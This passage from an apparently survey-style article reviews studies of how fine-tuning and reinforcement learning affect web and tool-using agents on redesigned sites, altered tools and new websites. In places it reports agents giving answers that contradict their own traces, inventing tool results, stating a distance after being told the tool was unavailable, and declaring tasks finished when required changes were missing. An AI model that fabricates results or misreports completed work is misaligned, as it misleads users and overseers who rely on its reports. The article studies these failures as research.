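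The Thinking model scored 1.4 points lower after training than before. That is a difference of about one goal, so it is best read as no effect, even though the same demonstrations helped Qwen-3 4B a great deal. Ishmam and Marino suggest that the teacher's style of reasoning may clash with the model's own. One task they print asks which of two plane crashes killed more people. The untrained model took the number in one headline and immediately gave a wrong answer. After training, it planned to open both articles and compare the counts. This was a better plan, but the model's overall success rate did not improve.

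Some agents' actions contradicted their traces. One agent counted the articles about Morocco from 2009, recorded in its trace and its memory note that there was one, and then told the user "Two". Ishmam and Marino describe such mismatches as common, especially in final answers and in untrained agents, but they don't count them. In the coding agents that Bouzenia and Pradel studied, less than 4% of steps had mismatches. Web agents may contradict their traces more often, or the mismatches may only seem common because the striking cases are memorable.

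The 37.7% figure is probably a little optimistic, because Ishmam and Marino used the test tasks on version 6 to choose the number of passes over the training data. On those tasks, Qwen-3 4B scored 31.4% after one pass, 38.5% after three and 30.1% after five. The best of several noisy scores tends to overstate how good the chosen setting is.

### Training on one design or on five

To see how agents cope with a redesign, Ishmam and Marino trained agents on the full responses from some versions and tested them on all six. These are the results for Qwen-3 4B, with italics marking scores on versions missing from the training data.

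| Training versions | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | *22.0* | *18.4* | *19.4* | *20.7* | *18.8* | *23.0* |
| 1 | 23.0 | *19.1* | *16.5* | *15.2* | *9.7* | *12.9* |
| 5 | *13.6* | *18.8* | *15.5* | *16.8* | 20.1 | *17.8* |
| 1 to 5 | 31.7 | 30.4 | 31.7 | 31.3 | 31.0 | *29.7* |
| 1 to 6 | 39.8 | 35.6 | 40.8 | 36.6 | 34.9 | 38.5 |

Training on version 1 barely helped on version 1 and lowered the score on version 5 from 23.0% untrained to 9.7%. That drop of 13.3 points, or about 14 goals, is larger than the 10-point margin for two separate samples of this size. An agent trained on version 5 did worst on version 1. This is the clearest evidence from web agents that demonstrations of a single design can make an agent worse at other designs of the same site.

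The agent trained on five versions did almost as well on the sixth, which was new to it, scoring 29.7% compared with an average of 31.2% on the familiar designs. The agent trained on version 1 scored 10 points lower on unfamiliar designs than on familiar ones.

It is less certain that this agent beat the untrained model on the new design, because its lead of 6.7 points, or about seven goals, could be due to chance. The other models don't settle the question. Llama rose from 0.8% to 26.2% on version 6, but since it started near zero, it may mostly have learned basic browser operation. The Thinking model fell from 29.5% to 27.9%.

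Training on five versions instead of one also increases the amount of data, from at most 128 demonstrations to as many as 640. The score rose from 23.0% to 31.7% even on version 1, whose design was already familiar, so some of the benefit comes from the extra data. But the extra data is a poor explanation for the smaller gap between familiar and new designs. A cleaner test would train two agents on 128 demonstrations each, one using a single design and the other using five.

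Adding version 6 to the training data raised the score on version 6 by 8.8 points. It also raised the scores on the other five versions, which were already in the data, by an average of 6.3 points. But the Thinking model's average over all versions was lower after training on six versions (27.4%) than after training on five (31.4%). It is hard to see why a sixth version would help one model so much and hurt a closely related one, unless scores differ by several points between training runs by chance, as D'Amour and colleagues found in other systems.

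Training on narrow demonstrations can hurt an agent even when the design stays the same. When the Thinking model trained on version 1 alone, its score on version 1 fell from 29.1% to 14.6%. Training on designs one after another can also undo earlier progress. Agents that trained on version 6 and then on version 1 got worse at version 6.

Ishmam and Marino also report a flip rate, the share of goals that an agent solves in at least one version and fails in at least one other. Training on all versions lowered it from 75% to 64% for Qwen-3 4B. They attribute flips to the design, but luck can cause them too. An agent with a 20% chance of solving any goal in any of the six versions would flip $1 - 0.8^6 - 0.2^6 \approx 74\%$ of them even if the design made no difference, so the 75% alone doesn't show that design matters. The drop after training is more informative, because at the trained model's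 38% success rate, luck alone would have raised the flip rate to about 94%.

### Distance from familiar designs

Ishmam and Marino explain these results by how close a new design is to the ones in training. Let $\mathcal{L}_v(\theta)$ be the expected loss of policy $\theta$ in predicting the teacher's responses on version $v$. They define the distance between two versions as the largest difference in loss that any candidate policy could have between them,

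$$D(u,v) = \max_{\theta' \in \Theta}\big|\mathcal{L}_u(\theta') - \mathcal{L}_v(\theta')\big|,$$

and it follows that for a new version $u$ and a set of training versions $V$,

$$\mathcal{L}_u(\theta) \le \min_{v \in V}\big\{\mathcal{L}_v(\theta) + D(u,v)\big\}.$$

Suppose the agent has a loss of 0.2 on its only training version, and the redesign is at a distance of 0.5 from that version. Its loss on the redesign is then at most 0.7. If the developer adds a second version that is at a distance of 0.1 from the redesign, and the agent's loss on it is 0.25, the limit falls to 0.35. For a given policy, adding versions can lower the limit but never raise it.

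This fits the steady decline of Qwen-3 4B from version 1 to version 5, but it fits Llama's scores less well. Trained on version 1, Llama scored 18.1%, 15.9%, 12.0%, 17.8% and 7.1% on the first five versions, with an unexplained recovery on version 4.

The bound doesn't show what the agent learned. $D$ is a worst case over all policies, including the one in the toy shop that always types into element 12, for which moving the search box is a drastic change. A policy that looks for a search box by its function may do far better than the bound requires. The inequality holds both for an agent that has memorised five layouts and finds the sixth similar to one of them, and for an agent that can read any layout. The experiment can't fully separate these two agents either, because the six designs share their content and tasks.

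### Changing the tools

Lv and colleagues could make more precise changes because they built a small, artificial environment. Their agents answer questions about places in Beijing using 12 tools. One tool turns a place's name into coordinates, another turns coordinates into a phone number, and a third turns a phone number into a name. Others calculate distances or ticket prices. Random strings replace the real names and phone numbers, so an agent can't answer from memory. Each question takes one to six steps.

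The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 6,050 examples, using either SFT on correct runs or GRPO, with similar amounts of computation. They then changed the environment and sorted the changes into four tiers: perception (understanding the request and the tools), interaction (responding to what a tool returns), reasoning (following changed rules and dependencies) and internalisation (recognising impossible tasks and working in a new subject area).

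The table shows selected results as the percentage of 880 test questions each agent answered correctly. Where a change affects a single tool, the figures are for the adult ticket price tool.

| Tier | Change | Untrained | SFT | RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| – | None | 29.3 | 82.3 | 91.4 |
| 1 | Long, rambling requests | 14.0 | 75.2 | 61.0 |
| 1 | Random name for a tool | 21.6 | 66.8 | 79.2 |
| 1 | Familiar name, new meaning | 20.6 | 40.8 | 64.3 |
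| 2 | Results in a different format | 29.3 | 82.2 | 90.5 |
| 2 | Tool returns nothing | 18.1 | 45.8 | 50.0 |
| 2 | Error message names a replacement tool | 23.2 | 48.9 | 88.5 |
| 3 | New discount in the tool's description | 28.0 | 68.9 | 92.3 |
| 3 | Order of dependencies reversed | 20.2 | 39.7 | 43.6 |
| 4 | Medical services instead of places | 26.8 | 59.2 | 87.8 |

Only some questions need the ticket price tool, so where that tool changed, the losses on those questions are larger than the table shows.

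The SFT agent beat the untrained model in every row. Lv and colleagues write that SFT degrades, meaning that the agent is less accurate than it was on unchanged tools. A developer choosing between these two models would pick the fine-tuned one, at least if the task is always possible.

### Familiar names and ignored messages

In training, `get_adult_cost_by_name` returns the discounted price of an adult ticket. In the hardest first-tier test, the tool keeps its name, but its description limits it to service fees and forbids the old use. A new tool, `fetch_grownup_price_using_name`, returns the discounted price instead. The SFT agent lost half its accuracy and made 23% of all its calls to the forbidden tool, compared with 5% for the RL agent and under 2% for the untrained model. The untrained model had not learned the old use, so the SFT agent must have picked up the habit from the demonstrations.

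*Don't Adapt Small Language Models for Tools* (2025) also supports the point about names. It finds that renaming tools to suit a model still helps after fine-tuning. Renaming raised a fine-tuned Qwen2.5-3B's score on tasks with several tools from 64.6% to 77.8%, though it lowered the score on one other kind of task.

RL did worse than SFT when the request itself changed. One test rewords a plain request for a distance as "Spatially, what's the meter gap between" two places, and another surrounds the request with polite chatter. The RL agent lost 17 points on the first and 30 on the second, while the SFT agent lost 4 and 7. This weakness, which Lv and colleagues mention only briefly, doesn't fit the idea that RL simply makes an agent better at reading its instructions.

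In the second tier, the tools return messages explaining what has changed, typically something like "The tool is unavailable now! Please use the 'lookup_location_latlong' tool instead." The RL agent nearly always switched, while the SFT agent often made up a result as if the first call had worked. In one run, a tool returned a message that its `mode` setting now had to be 3. The RL agent repeated the call with 3, but the SFT agent made up an explanation of what mode 3 meant and tried to look up a phone number.

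Lv and colleagues score adaptation as $e^{-(n-1)}$, where $n$ is the number of invalid attempts, so an agent that adapts after one failure scores 1. When the message named a replacement, the untrained model averaged between 0.72 and 1.00, depending on the tool. After SFT the range was 0.12 to 0.32, and after RL it was 0.99 to 1.00. The untrained model could already use the suggested replacement, and SFT removed most of that ability. This looks like the forgetting that Shenfeld and colleagues describe, but in an agent that acts over several steps.

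The RL agent had also practised with failure, because bad calls during its training returned a basic error code, whereas the demonstrations contained no failures. As in other comparisons of SFT and RL, the agents therefore differed in both training method and data. Both did badly when a tool returned nothing, not even an error message.

### Changed rules, reversed steps and impossible tasks

One third-tier test changes the rule in a tool's description. The tool for adult tickets used to return half the original price, and now it returns a tenth. Asked for an original price after the tool returned 18.8, the SFT agent wrote in its trace that the discount factor was now 0.1, but then gave 18.8 / 0.1 as 94 instead of 188. Its answer came from an old rule, since 94 is 18.8 / 0.2, and 0.2 was the factor for children's tickets in training. The change did not affect the RL agent.

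Both agents lost about half their accuracy when the dependencies between tools were reversed. In training, the agent had to find the coordinates before it could get from a name to a phone number. In the test, the tool that took a name returned the phone number, so the agent had to rebuild its plan from the tool descriptions. Both agents often called tools from the old chain that no longer existed. RL had taught the agent to cope with a changed name, value or message, but not to work out a new order of steps.

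The fourth tier includes tasks that have no solution, either because a necessary tool fails and nothing can replace it or because the question leaves out essential information. The untrained model refused 12% of the tasks with a failed tool, and the SFT agent refused 0.2%. In one case, the SFT agent received a message that the distance tool was not available but still reported a distance of 10,343.2 metres. The RL agent, which had been rewarded only for answers, usually noticed the problem but seldom refused. In the same situation, it wrote that the tool seemed to be unavailable and then assumed a distance of about 10,000 metres.

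In the same tier, the whole task moves to a new subject. Phone numbers become emergency hotlines and ticket prices become the cost of a check-up, but the connections between the tools stay the same. The RL agent lost less than 4 points after this change, while the SFT agent lost 23.

### How general the tool results are

Lv and colleagues repeated some of the tests with a real service that calculates driving distances and found the same pattern. This suggests that the earlier results weren't just a product of using artificial tools, but the evidence still comes from one model and one small set of tasks.

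With a random name for the distance tool, the SFT agent's accuracy rose from 45% after 200 training steps to 60% after 800, and its share of invalid calls fell from 14% to 9%. These results qualify their claim that SFT agents become less robust the longer they train. Errors with the renamed tool grew only relative to the agent's error rate on unchanged tools, which fell faster.

The advantage of RL may also be smaller in other settings. *SFT or RL for Tool-Calling Agents?* (2026) compares models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters. It finds that SFT is consistently better on data similar to its training data and that GRPO has only a modest advantage on other datasets. Its SFT runs used LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones unchanged. That may preserve more of the starting model than the full fine-tuning Lv and colleagues used.

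### Demonstrations in which things go wrong

If clean demonstrations are the problem, a developer can add some that aren't clean. Lv and colleagues replaced 30% of the SFT data with altered runs of three kinds:

- In some, a tool returns an unexpected message, and the demonstration shows how to recover. A normal step consists of an action and its result, $(a, o)$. The altered version is $(a, o_{\text{change}}, a', o)$, where $a'$ is the corrected action.
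- In others, a tool fails for good, and the demonstration ends with a refusal.
- In the rest, the tools have different names and reworded descriptions.

The next table shows the results after 800 steps. The first three columns of figures give the percentage change in accuracy from the score on unchanged tools, so −50 means the agent lost half its accuracy, not 50 percentage points. The last column gives the share of impossible tasks the agent refused.

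| Training data | Familiar name, new meaning | Message names a replacement | Third-tier test | Refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean runs only | −50.4 | −45.3 | −28.0 | 0.2 |
| All three kinds added | −4.1 | −5.3 | −9.8 | 99.6 |
| Unexpected messages only | −30.1 | −3.2 | −27.0 | 1.7 |
| Refusals only | −38.9 | −36.5 | −31.7 | 99.2 |
| New names only | −14.9 | −34.2 | −10.6 | 2.1 |

Trained with ordinary SFT and no reward, the agent now lost 4% of its accuracy to the trap instead of 50%. Varying the share of altered runs between 20% and 40% made little difference. Most of the failures therefore came from gaps in the demonstrations rather than from SFT itself.

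Lv and colleagues label the third column as the test with reversed dependencies, but its SFT figures match their results for the move to medical services at every stage of training. Their detailed results for reversed dependencies show a loss of about 52% at 800 steps, not 28%. The repair therefore seems to help with a new subject area, but there is no good evidence that it helps an agent work out a new order of steps.

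### Better reasoning or wider coverage

The results in the bottom half of the table mostly suggest that the agent copes with the kinds of changes its training examples covered. Training on each kind of altered run fixed the failure it resembled and helped much less with the others. Runs with unexpected messages barely improved refusal, while runs with refusals raised it from 0.2% to 99.2%, as one would expect if the agent had learned from examples a simple rule to stop when the tool is gone for good.

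The training and test changes also overlap more than they should. Lv and colleagues say they generated the altered runs without knowledge of the test variations. But they describe the unexpected messages as including redirections to another tool, which is what the second-tier test measures.

Some of the improvement extended to situations the agents had not trained on. The agent trained only on new names saw synonyms and small alterations, but never a familiar tool with a forbidden use, yet it mostly avoided this trap. It also coped much better with medical services, although nothing in its training was medical. This is probably because unreliable names in training forced it to read the descriptions, which also helps with forbidden uses and medical services. The agent trained on all three kinds of run was also somewhat selective about refusing, giving up when no alternative existed and continuing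 when one did.

So the agent probably did learn a modest procedure, which is to check the parts of the input that varied in training. Lin and colleagues got the same effect in Sokoban by varying the names of the moves, and the web agents trained on five designs may have learned something similar about search boxes and menus. This is robustness in the sense used earlier, but it isn't evidence that the agent can plan better. A developer would learn more from a test that changes something every demonstration held constant, as the reversed dependencies did.

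### Stronger agents and broken pages

Agents built on large commercial models also do worse when a website changes. Yin, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *Constructing Challenging Browser-Use Tasks by Controlled Environment Interventions*, ran 519 web tasks twice, once on a normal site and once with a fault or complication that a competent user could work around. They tested six agents built on models such as Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7, which newer models have since replaced. The agents' success rates fell by 22.9 percentage points on average. People's success rates fell by 10.0 points on their first attempt and 5.7 on a second.

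The size of the drop depended on the kind of change. The average drop was only about 7 points when the obvious button was missing and the agent had to find another way, which is the closest case to a redesign. These tasks were also hard on the normal sites, so scores had less room to fall. The drop was about 33 points when the agent needed to check whether its action had worked. The most damaging fault was a false report of success when the site had saved nothing, and agents failed 70% of those runs. In three quarters of all failures, the agent declared the run finished although a required change was missing.

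*StressWeb* (2026) also found that 58% of runs on normal sites contained the same action twice in a row. This rose only to 62% when the page's underlying structure changed, but to 96% when its meaning changed.

Yin and colleagues' agents run on large commercial models, which developers train on far more than recorded runs of web tasks, so the agents' results can't be attributed to SFT. These agents mostly cope with a button that has moved, but like the SFT agent in the Beijing tests, they assume an action worked without checking. A recording of a successful purchase will rarely show anyone reloading the basket to check that the item is there.

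## How agents trained on demonstrations do on new websites

A website that no demonstration covered may differ from the training sites in its menus, forms, content and tasks, so an agent has to rely on what it learned about websites in general or already knew from pretraining. The strongest evidence that ordinary supervised fine-tuning helps on new websites comes from Lù and Reddy, who trained Qwen3.5-9B on WebArena's six sites and tested it on ServiceNow, the office platform behind WorkArena.

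### Training on 2,322 successful runs

Lù and Reddy used language models for every job that people usually do in collecting demonstrations. Gemini 3 Pro explored each site in the role of one of 250 invented users, then wrote tasks based on what it had found, with hints about what a correct result would look like. It attempted each task on a fresh copy of the site, without the hints. The same model then used the hints to judge which attempts had succeeded. Of 3,000 tasks, 2,322 produced a successful run. The student was trained on the 16,353 steps from these runs, each with a reasoning trace, without RL.

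The table shows success rates in percent before and after training, for Qwen3.5-9B and a smaller model trained on the same data.

| Benchmark | Sites in the training data | Qwen3.5-4B | Qwen3.5-9B | Gemini 3 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebArena | All | 24.1 → 35.2 | 31.0 → 41.5 | 51.2 |
| VisualWebArena | Two of three | 24.7 → 30.1 | 28.5 → 33.9 | 49.0 |
| WorkArena, basic tasks | None | 33.6 → 44.8 | 33.3 → 51.5 | 79.7 |
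| WorkArena++, longer tasks | None | 1.6 → 3.8 | 2.2 → 9.7 | 41.6 |

On WebArena, the trained 9-billion-parameter model matched the untrained Qwen3.5-27B, which is three times its size. It gained even more, 18.2 points, on the basic WorkArena tasks, although it had never trained on that platform. Memorising the layouts of six sites could not alone have produced that improvement.

### Mostly better at placing orders

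The gains on WorkArena were uneven. The next table gives the number of episodes each model completed, worked out from Lù and Reddy's percentages.

| Basic WorkArena task | Episodes | Qwen3.5-4B | Qwen3.5-9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordering from a catalogue | 90 | 41 → 83 | 52 → 87 |
| Reading a chart | 40 | 24 → 23 | 17 → 26 |
| Creating a record | 50 | 19 → 20 | 16 → 23 |
| Navigating | 30 | 19 → 15 | 16 → 21 |
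| Sorting a list | 60 | 7 → 7 | 8 → 12 |
| Filtering a list | 60 | 1 → 0 | 1 → 1 |

Ordering tasks account for 35 of the larger model's 60 extra successes. They account for all of the smaller model's gain, since the smaller model did slightly worse on everything else combined. Ordering a laptop on ServiceNow is a lot like buying something from WebArena's shop. In both, the agent finds the product, sets the options and quantity, and submits the form. In one example, the untrained model reached the laptop's page but went back and forth over its options for 15 actions without placing the order, while the trained model filled in the form and placed the order in 5 actions.

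Lù and Reddy conclude that the demonstrations taught general web skills such as filling in forms and reading tables, and note that the WorkArena tasks share a structure with those on WebArena. At least for ordering, a procedure did transfer. But Qwen3.5-9B may already have known how to order, and learned from the demonstrations mainly to finish without hesitating. Even without this training, Qwen3.5-27B completed 95.6% of the ordering episodes, and an older 8-billion-parameter Qwen model completed 83.3%.

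The results on longer tasks suggest the same limits. The trained 9-billion-parameter model completed 18 of 185 WorkArena++ tasks, up from 4, and nearly all the extra successes came from filtering, one of five categories. This category evidently covers different work from the basic filtering episodes, because Gemini 3 Pro completed 81% of its tasks but only 35% of those episodes. The trained model also handled none of the 26 impossible tasks correctly, while the untrained Qwen3.5-27B handled half of them correctly. The training data contained only successful runs, so it probably included few examples of an agent rightly giving up, a gap that also hurt Lv and colleagues' tool-using agent.

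### What the teacher's reasoning added

Lù and Reddy trained more copies of Qwen3.5-9B on altered versions of the data to test whether the traces mattered. The scores are success rates on 381 WebArena tasks.

| Traces in the training data | Success rate |
|---|---|
| No training | 31.0 |
| Complete | 41.5 |
| Removed | 33.6 |
| Cut off after 500 characters | 31.0 |
| Cut off after 250 characters | 26.8 |
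| From Gemini 3 Pro with a larger thinking budget | 24.4 |

Removing the traces lowered the student model's score by 7.9 points, most of its gain. Shortening them lowered it even more. Full traces averaged about 1,000 characters, so the shortened ones often ended before the reasoning was complete, and Lù and Reddy suggest that the student learned to cut its own reasoning short. If so, it copied the form of the traces even when that made it a worse agent.

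The last row is surprising because one might expect a teacher that thinks longer to write better demonstrations. Lù and Reddy attribute the result to the teacher doing more of its reasoning out of sight and writing only a summary in the visible trace, which left the student less to learn from.

These results show that complete traces made better training data, but not that the trained agent acted on its own traces. Establishing that would require a substitution test like Liu and colleagues'. The model trained without traces presumably also wrote none when tested, so it could have scored lower because it had less opportunity to reason in writing, rather than because it had learned less.

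This comparison also covers only WebArena, whose sites were in the training data. Nobody has reported how the model trained without traces does on WorkArena. If it placed orders there as well as the model trained with traces, that would mean written reasoning contributes little to the transfer to a new platform.

### Choosing steps and rewriting traces

Pesaran Zadeh and colleagues, who include Lù and Reddy, worked with AgentTrek's existing demonstrations instead of collecting new ones. Their method, WEASEL, keeps about three steps from each trajectory. It looks for the set of steps $J$ that maximises

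$$\sum_{j \in J} \Phi(j) + \lambda \sum_{\substack{i,j \in J \\ i<j}} D(i,j),$$

where $\Phi(j)$ measures how closely the page at step $j$ matches the goal in meaning, and $D(i,j)$ measures how different two steps are. The difference can be in the pages or in the agent's responses, whichever is larger, and $\lambda$ sets the balance between relevance and variety. In a demonstration of buying a kettle, the list of kettles would score well on relevance. Scrolling down the same list would add little variety, so the method might keep the search, one product page and the checkout.

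They also trimmed each training page to the elements near the correct one. None of the test sites was used for training. The table lists the Qwen2.5-7B score before each slash and the Qwen3-8B score after it.

| Training data | WebArena | MiniWoB | WorkArena, basic | WorkArena++ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.2 / 18.0 | 41.8 / 61.1 | 4.8 / 35.2 | 0.0 / 1.7 |
| All 52,000 steps | 8.7 / 18.2 | 44.6 / 59.4 | 12.1 / 33.3 | 0.4 / 2.1 |
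| All steps, trimmed pages | 8.6 / 12.7 | 47.7 / 40.3 | 12.4 / 15.5 | 0.4 / 2.6 |
| 10,000 random steps, trimmed pages | 8.1 / 17.5 | 46.7 / 61.4 | 9.8 / 33.9 | 3.0 / 3.4 |
| 10,000 steps chosen by WEASEL, trimmed pages | 9.5 / 19.2 | 48.0 / 61.9 | 12.4 / 38.8 | 4.7 / 4.3 |

WEASEL had the best score, or tied for it, in every column for both models. For Qwen2.5-7B, it took less than a tenth of the training time that the full data did. Most of its leads are small, so its consistency across benchmarks is better evidence than any single gap. On WebArena, it raised Qwen3-8B's score by only 1.2 points.

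Qwen2.5-7B scored 10.9% on WebArena-Lite with steps chosen for relevance alone, 7.9% with steps chosen for variety alone, and 14.5% with steps chosen for both. It scored 9.1% with random steps, so variety seems to help only when the steps are also relevant to the goal. But the main settings were the best of those tried on this benchmark, so 14.5% may slightly overstate how well the method works.

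Pesaran Zadeh and colleagues made another change to the method for Qwen3-8B, which reasons at length by default. They found that training it on another model's traces could leave it worse than before, and they blame a clash between the two models' styles of reasoning. They therefore showed Qwen3-8B each correct action and had it write a new trace leading up to that action. The table shows how many of WebArena-Lite's 165 tasks each version solved, calculated from the percentages.

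| Steps | Original traces | Qwen3-8B's own traces |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 27 | 30 |
| Chosen by WEASEL | 28 | 35 |

The untrained model solved 27. Chance could explain much of these small differences, but the writing style of the traces is also a plausible cause. SFT changes a model most on tokens to which the model assigns low probability, so when the prose is unfamiliar, much of the training goes into changing how the model writes. When the trace is in the model's own style, more of the training goes into the actions.

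If this is right, the traces did not help by passing on the expert's reasoning. Qwen3-8B already had the correct action when it wrote each one, so they were justifications after the fact, yet they worked better than the originals.

The trimmed pages may be another reason, besides style, that training hurt. The largest drop came when Qwen3-8B trained on all the trimmed pages, which lowered its score on basic WorkArena tasks from 35.2% to 15.5%. Trimming a page around the correct element usually leaves that element near the middle, so a model could learn to look there, a shortcut that fails on full pages. Pesaran Zadeh and colleagues don't test this explanation, and training on this dataset did not hurt Qwen2.5-7B in the same way.

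Traces from another model can sometimes help, as Gemini's complete traces helped Qwen3.5-9B a great deal. The two studies used different students, teachers and amounts of training. Pesaran Zadeh and colleagues also trained only a small set of added weights, with a very low learning rate for Qwen3-8B. It isn't clear which of these differences matters most.

### Short skills instead of whole tasks

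A developer could also record single operations, such as setting a price slider or editing a spreadsheet cell, and leave the agent to combine them. *Back to Basics* tests this approach with 65 artificial websites built around 37 such operations. The researchers generated 3,128 short demonstrations on 52 of the sites and kept the other 13 for testing.

After fine-tuning, Qwen3.5-4B got much better at single operations but not at whole tasks. Nearly every demonstration ended after one operation, regardless of whether the task was finished, and the trained agent often stopped after one too. Preventing it from stopping early was not enough to fix its performance on whole tasks.

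Adding a planner helped. The planner, an untrained copy of the same model, broke the task into short instructions, and the trained copy carried them out one at a time, with up to 15 actions for each. The researchers also trained another copy on the same amount of whole-task demonstrations from the same sites. The table shows success rates on whole tasks.

| Agent | New artificial sites | WebArena-Lite | WebVoyager | Online-Mind2Web |
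|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained, alone | 38.7 | 27.1 | 45.5 | 17.9 |
| Trained on short skills, alone | 39.2 | 20.3 | 32.8 | 8.6 |
| Planner with untrained copy | 45.2 | 30.7 | 59.9 | 21.8 |
| Planner with copy trained on whole tasks | 47.8 | 34.2 | 62.1 | 23.2 |
| Planner with copy trained on short skills | 58.1 | 36.4 | 65.5 | 33.9 |

With a planner, agents trained on short skills beat those trained on whole tasks on all four benchmarks. Their 10.7-point lead on Online-Mind2Web is very unlikely to be due to chance. Their lead on the artificial sites is less certain after correcting for multiple comparisons, and their leads on the other two benchmarks are small.

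This comparison favours training on short skills, because the planner gives the kind of instruction that those demonstrations taught the agent to follow. The researchers don't report how the copy trained on whole tasks does without the planner. Their results support using demonstrations to improve individual operations and an untrained planner to combine them.

Performing each operation well matters more as tasks get longer. Across ten untrained agents, the success rate on tasks with $n$ operations was about $0.62^n$, or 62% for one operation and 24% for three. On tasks with three or more operations, the planner and the agent trained on short skills together succeeded 33.3% of the time, compared with 14.5% for the untrained agent alone.

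Whole-task recordings can also leave out some operations almost entirely. In a survey of 15,700 tasks from four datasets, only 0.3% of the labelled operations involved dragging. Agents built for web or computer use were better than general models at typing but worse at dragging (9% against 18%), although the test had only 17 dragging operations.

### Skills written out as instructions

*Scalable Behaviour Cloning on Browser Using via Skill Distillation* (Jiang, Peng and colleagues, 2026) uses demonstrations without training the agent. A language model reads recordings of people using websites and writes short guides that the agent can consult. Each guide covers when it applies, what steps to take, how to recognise success and what to do if something fails. The guides leave out screen positions and element identifiers.

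The same agent, running on Claude Sonnet 4.6, completed 60.5% of 258 WebArena tasks without the guides and 81.4% with them. On 152 tasks on live websites, its completion rate rose from 32.9% to 68.4% with the guides. In one example, the agent had to change a web page stored on GitLab. It changed a plausible project setting instead when it had no guide, but edited the right file and saved the change when it had one.

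These gains are not evidence of transfer to new websites. The WebArena guides came from demonstrations of the same family of tasks. On the live sites, the agent received a guide matched to the task or its domain, and the model that wrote the guides had access to the benchmark's marking criteria. Even with answers removed, the guides were based on very similar tasks, and often on the same one.

A recording can contain a useful procedure even after the surface details have gone. On a sample of 30 tasks, guides that Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote from recordings raised the scores of two agents by 24 and 20 points, while guides by a weaker model, Qwen 3.7 Plus, hardly helped. The quality of the guide depended on how well the model understood the recording. Agents that could depart from a guide when it didn't fit the page succeeded on 81.4% of the WebArena tasks, compared with 77.5% when they had to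 follow it regardless.

Jiang and colleagues didn't fine-tune a model on the same recordings, so their results don't show whether SFT would have extracted the same procedures.

### Practice on copies of real websites

In *Safe and Scalable Web Agent Learning via Recreated Websites*, a coding agent builds working copies of real sites for about $3.60 each. The researchers had small models attempt tasks on 97 of these copies, used a program to check whether each task was completed, and fine-tuned each model on its own successful runs. They compared this with fine-tuning on two public sources of demonstrations: Synatra, which turns written tutorials into trajectories, and the Agent Data Protocol, which puts many existing datasets into one format. Scores before the slash are for Qwen3-4B, and scores after it are for Llama-3.2-3B.

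| Training data | WebArena-Lite | Online-Mind2Web |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7.9 / 3.0 | 13.2 / 11.4 |
| Synatra | 3.6 / 6.1 | 14.5 / 14.5 |
| Agent Data Protocol | 6.1 / 9.1 | 11.4 / 24.1 |
| Own successes on copied sites | 13.9 / 12.7 | 20.5 / 24.5 |

Fine-tuning on the mixed public data did not help Qwen3-4B. Its scores fell by three tasks on one benchmark and four on the other, but drops this small are weak evidence of harm. The researchers think the datasets had conflicting reasoning styles and action formats, which made it hard for the model to learn a consistent format.

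Llama gained from the mixed data, most on Online-Mind2Web. The researchers attribute much of that gain to overlap with the benchmark, since the mixture includes the original Mind2Web demonstrations, so the gain is poor evidence of how the agent does on new sites.

Both models improved on both benchmarks after training on their own successful attempts, and none of the copied sites used for training was a copy of a test site. This agrees with Pesaran Zadeh and colleagues' finding that a model learns better from text in its own style. But the sites, the tasks and the checking also differed. A cleaner comparison would train the same model on a stronger model's successful attempts on the same copied sites.

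Scores generally rose as the researchers added more copies of sites, so the number of sites also seems to matter. The training data still contained mistakes. When people reviewed a sample of the tasks, they found that the checking program had judged success correctly only 76% of the time.

### Telling similar items apart

On a new site, an agent also has to avoid elements that closely resemble the correct one. In *From Imitation to Discrimination*, Peng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) describe an agent that is told to buy an iPhone 16 Pro but selects the iPhone 17 Pro listed beside it. They argue that SFT shows a model what to do but not what to avoid. This claim is a little too strong, because raising the probability of the correct element lowers the probability of the others. But if the demonstrations rarely require a choice between near-identical items, a model can score well without using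 the details that distinguish them.

In one study, researchers fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Coder-32B on Mind2Web, then added harder examples. For each correct element, they found the 20 most similar elements on the page, based on their attributes and position in the page's structure. They also changed some instructions to ask for something that wasn't on the page, with "None" as the correct answer. Another set of examples used artificial pages with varied layouts.

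The stage after SFT used ORPO, a preference method that trains the model to favour the correct answer over one of its own wrong answers. The final stage used RL. The table shows the percentage of individual steps that each version got right.

| Training | New tasks, mostly on familiar sites | New sites | New domains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original demonstrations | 38.8 | 33.8 | 36.3 |
| Similar elements and missing targets | 45.6 | 38.6 | 41.9 |
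| The same, with artificial pages | 53.1 | 45.0 | 45.2 |
| Then preference training | 55.5 | 51.0 | 53.1 |
| Then RL | 60.2 | 52.1 | 58.2 |

Training on harder examples, still with SFT, raised every score by about 5 to 7 points. The training set also grew from about 7,000 examples to 300,000, so the amount of data may explain part of the gain.

Peng and colleagues say the artificial pages kept the model from overfitting to particular layouts. The gains don't fit that explanation well, because the pages helped most on familiar sites (7.5 points) and least in new domains (3.3 points). Preference training helped least on familiar sites, adding 2.4 points there, 6.0 on new sites and 7.9 in new domains. Learning to reject its own mistakes may have made the model check details that matter on any site.

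Single-step scores don't show how often the agent would finish a purchase, or whether it would notice the wrong phone in its basket.

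## What reinforcement learning adds for web agents

Most of the agents that improved on new websites had learned only from successful runs, either a teacher's or their own. Developers often follow this training with RL so that the agent also learns from failed attempts. RL clearly helps on the kinds of task an agent practises. How much it helps on other tasks depends on how different they are and whether the agent's new habits still work on them.

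### SFT, RL or both

*How to Train Your LLM Web Agent* gives the most direct comparison. The researchers trained copies of Llama 3.1 8B with SFT alone, with GRPO alone, and with SFT followed by GRPO. RL is sensitive to settings such as the learning rate, so they tried 1,370 configurations. They tested the agents on WorkArena and on MiniWoB++, whose tasks take good agents only 2 to 5 steps. The table shows success rates in percent, with standard errors for the student model.

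| Training | MiniWoB++, new goals | MiniWoB++, new tasks | WorkArena, new goals | WorkArena, new tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 29.5 ± 2.3 | 36.4 ± 2.4 | 8.3 ± 1.5 | 4.2 ± 1.2 |
| RL | 43.5 ± 3.5 | 43.5 ± 3.5 | 8.0 ± 1.9 | 11.5 ± 2.3 |
| SFT | 55.2 ± 2.5 | 56.7 ± 2.5 | 28.4 ± 2.0 | 26.4 ± 2.0 |
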